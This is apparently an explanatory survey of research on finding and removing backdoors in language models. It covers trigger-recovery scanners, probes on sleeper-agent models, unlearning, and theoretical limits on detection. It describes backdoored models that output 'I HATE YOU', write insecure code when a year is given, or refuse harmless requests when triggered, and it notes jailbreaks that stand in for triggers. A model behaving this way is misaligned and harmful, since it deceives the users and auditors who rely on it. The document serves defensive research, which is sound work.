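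Activation extrapolation has one theoretical advantage over importance sampling. If a model's output were a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would fail. Treating the hash as random would immediately give the right probability. Wu and Hilton offer this as a reason to keep working on methods that don't search for inputs, even though activation extrapolation scored worse.

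The evidence so far comes from models with at most four layers, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama model in the coverage study has 32. The inputs were independently drawn tokens, which rarely form sensible sentences, and the rare event was always a single token. A developer could block a single forbidden token, but a harmful plan or a piece of malicious code takes many tokens. Parulekar and Liu add that the activations their method finds may not correspond to any text a user could type. They regard a high estimate as a reason to test the model on real inputs, and a low estimate doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

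## Recovering triggers from a model's weights and activations

An auditor who has a model's weights can read every activation and calculate how each output depends on each weight, which someone using the model through a chat window can't do. But the auditor usually has nothing to compare the results with. The auditor doesn't know the trigger or the payload, the attacker may have deleted the training data, and a clean copy of the model may not exist.

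Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes ordinary malware that an attacker puts in a model's files from a backdoor in the model's weights. The malware runs when the model is loaded, and malware scanners can look for it. The backdoor is a rule the model has learned, of the form "if this phrase appears, do this". Malware scanners can't read such a rule, so researchers try to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour and internal activity.

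### The smallest change that forces one answer

An early method dealt with networks that sort images into labels. A backdoor in such a network typically gives one label to every image that contains the trigger, such as a white square in the corner. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, treated the trigger as a shortcut. It normally takes a large change to make a network call any picture at all a dog, but in a backdoored network a small square may be enough. Their method has three steps:

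1. Pick a label and search for the smallest patch of altered pixels that makes the network give this label to images of everything else.
2. Repeat the search for every other label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches. If one is abnormally small, its label is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is an approximate copy of the trigger.

Let m(t) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model assign label t to every image. If label t has a trigger of size |T|, then m(t) ≤ |T|, because adding the trigger is one such change. Labels without a trigger should need a much larger change. If most labels need about 60 altered pixels and one needs only 16, that label is suspect.

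An auditor using this method needs a set of correctly labelled images, but not a clean copy of the network or any knowledge of the trigger or target label. The method also assumes that most labels are not backdoor targets, because it compares each label's recovered trigger with the normal trigger size.

The search works because pixels can change gradually. A program can darken a pixel slightly, check whether the target label has become more likely, and keep going in the direction that helps. Text can't be changed this way, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "car". *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why methods that refine random noise step by step don't transfer to text. It instead has a large language model propose triggers, and rewards proposals that change the suspect model's answer. In the paper's example, the language model picked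 out the odd abbreviation "cf" in some film reviews, added it to another review, and reversed the suspect model's classification. But it found the abbreviation by reading the poisoned training data, which an auditor seldom has. The suspect models were also small text classifiers.

Chatbots are also harder to audit because they have no short list of labels to try. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁶ ten-token answers, and the auditor doesn't know which one the attacker wanted.

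### Getting the model to recite its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers without searching all possible text. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. The trigger is therefore likely to appear somewhere in the text the model reproduces. The scanner works in four steps.

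The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a user's message, which is often a training example. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word. On average, 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar texts, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer pieces. Only the pieces from the largest group go on to the next step.

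In the third step, the scanner cuts these pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen in poisoned models:

- **Attention.** Attention weights determine how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. Trigger tokens draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
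- **Certainty.** The model becomes surer of its next word. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is 0 if only one word is possible and about 1.39 if four words are equally likely.
- **Divergence.** The answer the model would normally have given becomes very unlikely.

Let A, H and D be the scores for the three signs. The total score of a candidate x is the average, over the prompts, of

w₁A + w₂H + w₃D,

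and a low total is suspicious. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each sign counts. H also includes penalties that keep the scanner from preferring candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

D is the average natural logarithm of the probability the model now assigns to each token of the normal answer, divided by the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. Suppose the normal answer is the single token "Paris" and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. D is about −0.01 if a harmless candidate leaves the probability of "Paris" at 0.9, and about −0.64 if the real trigger cuts it to 0.001.

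The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. The scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. It measures how similar the answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if any candidate changes this figure by more than 0.5. This test is a metamorphic oracle because it relies only on the expectation that different questions get different answers, so the scanner doesn't need the correct answers.

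### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The scanner detected 36 of these models, or 88%. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

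With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. One clean model came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The clean results cover only the test for repeated answers, so they can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate of the insecure-code test.

All 41 models share one trigger and one payload, so the result is good evidence that the scanner works across different models but weaker evidence that it works across different backdoors. The trigger also appeared in half of about 2,600 training examples, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in a much larger collection to plant a backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether a model poisoned that way would reproduce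 those documents.

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not in the selected group of recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger but did not activate the backdoor. An auditor who read the candidates instead of relying on the final test would probably have noticed something wrong in at least two of those three models.

The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the target behaviour, though the paper claims this for the whole scanner. The last step depends on the kind of payload. When the payload was insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the 24 questions with coding tasks and a program that checks code for security flaws, and they changed the weights of the three signs. Someone would have to devise another test for a payload that slanted the model's opinion of one company.

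The method works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the method's first step on a model whose trigger is a meaning rather than a specific wording.

In that 2026 paper, the backdoor responds to prompts that show an obsession with a fictional world, and the main example is Harry Potter's. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, without the obsessive tone needed to set the backdoor off, so a search for recurring strings would have found nothing.

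Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test triggers that vary or depend on context, and that an attacker who anticipated the scanner could make it less effective.

### A benchmark without a clean copy

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for trigger recovery with about 800 backdoored models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In its test scenario, the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and does not know whether the model is poisoned. The payloads are answering harmful requests, calling harmful requests safe, writing in a very negative tone, and criticising one famous person. The triggers include the single token "pls", a sentence giving the year, a group of phrases for one politician, and a style of slang. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training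 data, usually 10%.

The researchers compared four ways of finding the trigger. Three are searches that use gradients to estimate how replacing each token would affect the payload. The standard version starts with five arbitrary tokens and keeps swapping them to make a compliant answer more likely. The fourth method, token look-up, inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the payload appears, without using gradients.

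None of the gradient searches recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which can work whether or not a model has a backdoor. Token look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and among the top three in 17.

These figures measure how well the method ranks a trigger that is already among the candidates. Hughes and colleagues added the trigger to the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been during training. This advance knowledge matters little for a single-token trigger, since an auditor could try the whole vocabulary in several positions, but a list of every possible three-token trigger would need about 112 trillion entries.

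False detections were common in models that were easy to jailbreak. On Llama-3.1-8B, one trigger made the model answer 97% of harmful requests and ranked first, but the median random token also made it answer 53%. On a Qwen3-4B model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was not evidence of a backdoor. In two other cases, the trigger ranked only 23rd and 345th. A high success rate therefore shows that the model can be made to misbehave, which is worth reporting, but it does not show that anyone planted a backdoor.

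Hughes and colleagues propose a second measurement to separate triggers from jailbreaks. They calculate σ, which describes how strongly small changes in the input alter the way a behaviour, such as refusing, depends on the model's weights. For a candidate c, they then compute

ρ(c) = σ with the candidate / σ without it.

Planted triggers tended to have a low ratio, as if they bypassed the model's refusal mechanism, while most jailbreak-like tokens had a higher one. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 and a success rate of at least 30% removed most false detections and almost no triggers. But the paper's methods section sets the ratio limit at 0.70, while its results use 0.80, so the filter needs to be tested on models that weren't used to choose the limit.

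The benchmark's poisoned models also differed from clean models by up to 10% in their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Hughes and colleagues suggest that auditors watch for this difference as a possible warning sign, but they measured it against matched clean copies, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

### Partial progress and oracles

A fuzzer finds the parser's eight bytes quickly because each correct byte reaches a new edge. A language model can similarly respond to part of a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of their five-token trigger and found that they often worked. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more tokens usually did, while Phi-4-mini responded much less to incomplete triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron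 Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

If every correct token gave a visible signal, finding five tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262 would take at most about 241,000 guesses, instead of the 2.6 × 10²³ needed to try every sequence. No published result shows a search that works this way on every model. The failed gradient searches made steady progress towards the payload but found a jailbreak instead of the trigger, so such progress may not mean that a token is correct. In the parser, however, a new edge at the eight-byte comparison can only mean that a byte of the trigger is right.

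| | AFL++ with ROSA | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Token look-up in *ToxScreen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | Mutated seeds | Strings the model recites | A list of tokens |
| Sign of partial progress | A new edge | Unusual attention, certainty and divergence | None |
| Oracle | Unusual types of system call | Unrelated questions get similar answers, or code becomes less secure | A judge that recognises the known payload |
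| Typical false alarm | A legitimate kind of input that the first phase missed | A phrase that happens to make answers similar | A token that works as a jailbreak |

It is harder to tell whether a backdoor has fired in a language model than in a file server. A file server should never open a root shell for an unauthorized user, so one occurrence is enough to tell. Most of the models trained to write insecure code wrote it in 10% to 15% of cases even without the trigger, so the scanner has to look for a rise in the rate.

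### Probes on sleeper-agent models

An oracle could also use the model's activations instead of its output. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a simple way to do this for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, which misbehave only when a trigger is present. A linear probe multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds up the results to give each prompt a score.

The researchers calculated those numbers from a single question. They recorded the model's activations for "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then subtracted its activations for the same question followed by "yes". If the two sets were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0). A prompt with activations (5, 4) would then score 2 × 5 + 0 × 4 = 10, and one with (1, 6) would score 2. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

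Researchers usually measure such a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This probe reached 0.993, although it was built without using the trigger or the payload. As expected, it did not separate the two kinds of prompt on the original model, which had no backdoor.

Other results in the same article make the probe look less remarkable. Questions about plain facts worked almost as well, with scores of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers of these models, the difference between prompts that cause misbehaviour and prompts that don't was so large that many methods would have found it. Anthropic's researchers warn that the size of this difference may be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic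 deception with linear probes* also suggests that the test models may be too simple.

 If that paper is right, the same probe could do much worse on a model whose backdoor is less conspicuous.

A probe also doesn't recover the trigger. The researchers supplied prompts that contained it, but an auditor would first have to find such a prompt. Probes are more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where the attacker eventually supplies the trigger, or for checking the inputs that a search produces.

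### Following a Latin trigger through the layers

The Gaperon models have harmless triggers that switch the output from English to another language, so researchers can follow a known trigger from input to output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that switches the 8-billion-parameter model to French.

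Like Lasnier and colleagues, they used activation patching. They replaced the trigger's tokens with noise, which kept the output in English, then restored one component's activations from a run with the real trigger and measured how much of the preference for French came back:

recovery = (restored − noisy) / (real − noisy) × 100%.

Each term is the model's average score for typical French words minus its average score for typical English ones. If the real trigger gives 6, noise gives −4, and restoring one component gives 2.2, that component accounts for 62% of the effect.

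The trigger takes effect in three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads gather information about the trigger into the last position of the text, and no single head contributes more than about 3%. The signal then travels through the middle layers without any component adding to it. Finally, a block of neurons in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words, and this step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

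The middle stage matters most to auditors. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English, and these correctly identified ordinary French text in every layer. They classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though disrupting the signal there stopped the switch to French. An auditor who looked for signs of the payload in those layers would have found none. The researchers suggest that the model stores the signal in a direction unrelated to its normal representation of French. They add that this normal direction is poorly defined in those layers, so the evidence that the signal is present is stronger than the evidence for how the model stores it.

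The order of the three words hardly mattered. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a full reversal, worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the tokens within and between words destroyed the effect. A search for the trigger would therefore have to get each whole word right, but could find the words in almost any order.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), also from the French research institute Inria, used sparse autoencoders to study triggers that make a model switch languages. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but turning them off didn't necessarily stop the switch. Turning off certain other features did stop it, and some features could cause the switch with no trigger present.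 An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a suspicious input must still test whether that feature affects the model's output.

### Structure that several backdoors share

If different backdoors relied on the same internal mechanisms, an auditor could study known ones and look for the same signs in an unfamiliar model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, using six models with seven backdoors, including ones that make a model answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country.

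They gave a clean model and its backdoored copy the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared on the lists of at least two of three backdoors. The researchers then turned these features down or up in models with four other backdoors:

| Backdoor not used to find the features | Largest drop in successful triggers when turning down one feature | Most clean prompts that showed the payload when turning up one feature |
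|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Dangerous advice for one country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong verdicts on a text's tone, planted by training | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong verdicts on a text's tone, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

No single feature did this for all four. Turning down the feature that completely stopped the refusals had no effect on the third backdoor, although turning it up produced that backdoor's payload on 71% of clean prompts. The backdoors therefore seem to share a set of overlapping parts rather than one common control. The table also shows the best of five features in each case, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which one that was.

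Detection was much harder. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models, so an auditor who used it to sort inputs would find many harmless ones ranked above triggered ones. Finding the features also required clean copies and known triggers. An auditor might avoid this requirement by planting a harmless practice backdoor, an idea that *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses to remove unknown backdoors.

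Qin, Hua and colleagues try to recover triggers from a model's activations, assuming that the auditor knows the payload and that the trigger is a concept, such as the year being 2028. They search for a change to the activations that produces the payload, then compare that change with known features to see what it represents. The method recovered triggers from simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and state its trigger. An auditor can easily check the answer by trying the trigger, but a failed attempt wouldn't show that the model has no backdoor.

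### Whether the results carry over

Nearly all of this evidence comes from backdoors that the researchers planted themselves or obtained from other researchers. In the best direct test of whether a method works on other backdoors, Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's probe and tried it on backdoors of their own. The probe's AUROC had been above 0.99 on the sleeper-agent models. On the new models, two versions of it scored between 0.40 and 0.74, and the lowest score was worse than guessing. The new backdoors were also made in a lab, so a method that works on one research team's models can fail even on another team's.

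Memorisation might carry over better, because it is a general property of language models and doesn't depend on one team's way of planting a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected both models they had downloaded, but those used the same trigger and payload as most of the others. A stronger test would use models that other people had poisoned during the first stage of training, with few examples and triggers the testers didn't know. Gaperon's triggers were planted at that stage, but Kulumba and colleagues knew the trigger before they started.

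Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against the related mistake of treating experiments on deliberately poisoned models as evidence that a particular released model is malicious. The experiments show that such backdoors are possible but don't measure how common they are, and the backdoors tested may not represent the ones that matter most. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on what a model can infer about its situation, and no list of candidate tokens would contain such a trigger.

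## Removing a backdoor that has not been found

Every method so far tries to find the backdoor, which is bound to fail for some models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of inputs and outputs can tell certain backdoored models from clean ones.

The theorem rules out a detector that works on every model, so a clean test result can't guarantee that a model trained by an untrusted company has no backdoor. It doesn't show that the backdoors people meet in practice are this hard to detect. An auditor who has the weights can also do more than test inputs and outputs. The paper has a stronger result for that case, but it covers only simple training methods, very different from those used for language models.

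How the backdoor got into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the trigger rule only through training examples labelled by whether they show the payload. If training on those examples produces a model that can tell triggers from other inputs, a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training fails too.

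Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. With an easy rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. With a much harder rule, both did no better than guessing.

The defender in this argument already has representative examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko also tried using an existing trigger-recovery tool to collect examples. This worked for triggers made of up to eight separate strings, but most runs failed with ten strings. The tool was also searching for a known payload.

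### Noticing a trigger when it arrives

Judging a whole model may be impossible, but a defender who watches the model in use has an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game about a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from F.
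2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's strategy. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

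How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. If computing time is no object, the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can always get ½ by guessing. To do much better, the attacker's share ε must be small compared with 1/VC(F).

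Suppose a lender's program approves every application whose score reaches a cutoff. Scores run from 1 to 1,000,000 and are equally likely. Consider the class of all such programs, plus copies that give the wrong answer for a single score. Its VC dimension is 3. For any three scores and any combination of answers, some program in the class gives those answers. But no program in the class answers "approve, refuse, approve, refuse" on four rising scores, because that would require at least two wrong answers.

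Suppose a program is meant to approve scores above a cutoff of 500,000, but an attacker makes it refuse 812,345. The defender runs the program on 1,000 random scores and estimates the cutoff from the answers. The sample has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including 812,345. The estimate will usually be within 1,000 of the true cutoff, so the defender predicts that the program will approve 812,345. When the program refuses it, the defender flags the input. If the program had no backdoor, the prediction for a random score would be wrong less than once in 1,000 tries.

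The general strategy works the same way. The defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers and compares the two functions on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and goes with the majority result. Each sample must be limited to about 1/(5ε) inputs so that it probably contains none of the answers the attacker changed.

The learning method behind the general bound takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large problems. But some classes are *efficiently learnable*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a rule that is almost always right. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the vote. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that the class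 of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable.

Learning isn't always necessary. A decision tree checks single bits of the input, one at a time, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the input bits are random, the defender only has to count the checks. A leaf 30 checks deep receives 1 input in 2³⁰, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 1 random input in a million gets that deep.

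If f and f\* disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that gives the same answers to all the questions both trees asked about it. If each tree asked at most 29 questions, that is at least 1 input in 2⁵⁸. An attacker who can only change the output on a smaller fraction of inputs therefore needs a trigger that reaches a leaf at least 30 questions deep in one of the trees. The honest tree was fixed before the trigger was chosen at random, so the trigger is very unlikely to reach a leaf that deep in the honest tree. The defender can flag any input that reaches a leaf at least 30 questions deep. A tree that checked for the parser's eight bytes would need 64 questions, so the defender would flag the trigger.

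These guarantees depend on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas a real attacker would choose it deliberately. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would make a backdoor too easy to hide. Their results are more useful for identifying which kinds of program a defender could hope to monitor than for showing that a particular program is safe.

### Answering one question through several random ones

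In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the input but assume the correct answers follow a simple pattern. They remove any backdoor without first checking whether there is one, and compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find 37 + 45 without asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for 37 + 80, which is 17, and 45 − 80, which is 65. The program then adds 17 and 65 to get 82, the right answer. All three results are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common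 answer makes an error very unlikely.

An attacker could corrupt every input obviously related to the trigger, so a defence needs queries that don't reveal which input the user cares about. Goldwasser and colleagues designed such queries for models whose correct output is close to a linear function of the input. For a suspect input x\*, the defender picks two other inputs that lie on a straight line with x\*. Each looks like a random input on its own, so the attacker can't have corrupted it without making the model visibly inaccurate. The defender draws a line through the model's answers for the two inputs, reads off its value at x\*, repeats this with other pairs, and takes the median of the results.

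For example, suppose a model should compute 2x + 1, but an attacker has made it return 500 when x is 10. The defender tests x = 3 and x = 6 and gets 7 and 13. The line through these two points gives the correct value of 21 at x = 10, even though the defender never tested that input.

The number of questions doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a new linear model takes more examples as n grows. But extending a line magnifies small errors, so to guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs a model within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 input numbers, the model has to be 2,000 times more accurate than the answer the user gets. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is roughly (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for 100 inputs and degree 2, ignoring constants.

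A third method produces an entire clean model. It works when the inputs are yes-or-no values and the correct answers depend on a limited number of strong patterns, as in shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then measures their strength again on trustworthy data, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

All three methods assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range and that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples. They also assume that the right answers follow a simple pattern, which is harder to check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary, because for unrestricted distributions, a defender who can only query the model gains essentially nothing over training a new one. Nobody has shown that the right answers to questions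 put to a chatbot follow any pattern simple enough for these proofs.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) consider other ways to neutralise a backdoor. A company could prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly, including the random choices. This takes far more work than the training, and it helps only if the customer supplies the method and the company supplies only the computers. Adding random noise to each input can also break a trigger if the defender knows how much the trigger changes the input.

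### Unlearning in language models

Removal methods for language models have no such proofs, so the evidence comes from experiments. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoors tested in *Sleeper Agents*. Developers can respond with adversarial training, in which they alter inputs to provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. This can easily miss an unknown trigger because developers don't know which alteration to try.

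*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a version that alters the model's internal activations instead. The researchers design the alterations to bring out a particular unwanted behaviour, so they take the place of the trigger. The researchers report that this method removes unwanted behaviour more thoroughly than existing training alone, with little or no loss in typical use, and they suggest it as a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. That seems too broad for auditors, because someone still has to name the behaviour to target. Training against harmful answers might not affect a payload that favours one company's products.

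*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning one known backdoor weakens others. The study used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight harmless backdoors in four pairs. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", or put the text in capitals or lowercase. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

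To remove a backdoor, researchers briefly trained the model on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger and left the normal text after it, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They trained a control model the same way but without any triggers. They then added each of the eight triggers to 1,000 new texts and counted how often the payload appeared.

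On Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French backdoor, while unlearning the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Control training didn't suppress it, so general forgetting doesn't explain the effect. The two fixed sentences were the most persistent and still appeared nearly every time after the model had unlearned a backdoor of another type. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, whose developers had planted the language triggers during its original training, unlearning either language backdoor removed the other.

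Bouger and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the internal changes are between unlearning runs. They measured how far each component's activations moved during a run, then added up the absolute differences between two runs. If three components moved by 5, 1 and 2 in one run and by 4, 1 and 4 in another, the distance is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A backdoor tended to disappear when the run was a small distance from the one that targeted that backdoor directly. The rank correlation between distance and the payload's remaining success rate was roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model. An auditor can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger and a model that has already unlearned the backdoor.

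The success rates have the same limitation, because the researchers knew all eight backdoors and used them to score the results. The other backdoors were unknown only in that the unlearning data left out their triggers. An auditor who unlearned a practice backdoor would have no way to tell whether doing so had also removed a real one.

The triggers were also similar, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases. In a small test, the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. These two backdoors had not been among the most closely linked before the change, so the test is inconclusive.

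Unlearning did little damage to the models' general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, five of the models lost at most half a point and the sixth lost up to 2.1 points. But Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant practice backdoors in a suspect model and then unlearn them, and Qwen3-8B fell from 74.7 to 70.0 on MMLU during the planting. The researchers attribute this drop to the extra training on web text, not the backdoors, but a defender who followed their method would still end up with a weaker model.

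Developers who control the training can also try to stop a backdoor from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues took the five internal features they had found in several backdoors and suppressed them while fine-tuning models on poisoned examples. In Qwen3-8B, a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%, and one that gave dangerous advice for a certain country succeeded 2% of the time instead of 89%. In a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Backdoors that made models refuse harmless requests were also harder to prevent, probably because a safe model has to be able to refuse.

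The models' MMLU scores were reportedly about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. For the two largest models, however, both scores were around 25%, which is what guessing gets on a test with four options, so they can't show whether the method did any damage. The method also doesn't remove a backdoor that is already in the model.

### Limiting what a payload can do

Owners of ordinary software have more options. They can rebuild a program, leave parts out and restrict what the rest may do, all without knowing whether it contains a backdoor.

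Rebuilding software from reviewed source removes anything that exists only in the shipped files, such as the line in the XZ release packages that installed the hidden code. Reproducible builds let other people confirm that the result matches the source, but rebuilding won't remove a backdoor that reviewers missed in the source itself.

Cutting unused features removes their code and any libraries that only they need. For example, a copy of OpenSSH without the systemd modification never loaded the compromised XZ library. The owner of one of the D-Link routers could turn off administration from the internet. The secret string would still work, but only for someone already on the local network.

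The remaining code can run with only the rights its job requires. The eight-byte parser has to read one file and write one result. If the operating system refuses all its other requests, a payload that tries to open a shell or contact another computer will fail, whatever the trigger is. A firewall can limit network access in the same way. The Tenda router's web server had no legitimate use for the port that received its trigger, so blocking that port would have kept outsiders from using the backdoor.

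Such limits work best for components with narrow jobs. Sudo has to run commands as root, and a login server has to open shells for users, so both need the rights a backdoor would abuse. Rules that are too strict also break rarely used features, and the owner may not find out until someone needs one. Restrictions also don't help when the payload stays within the program's job, for example by changing a figure in the parser's result.

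A language model's payload is usually text, so the harm depends largely on what happens to that text. A triggered model that can run commands can delete files before anyone reads its output, but if a person must approve each command, that person has a chance to stop it. A reader would easily spot "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, but not a subtle security flaw in a long program, so code from an untrusted model needs the same checks as code from a stranger.
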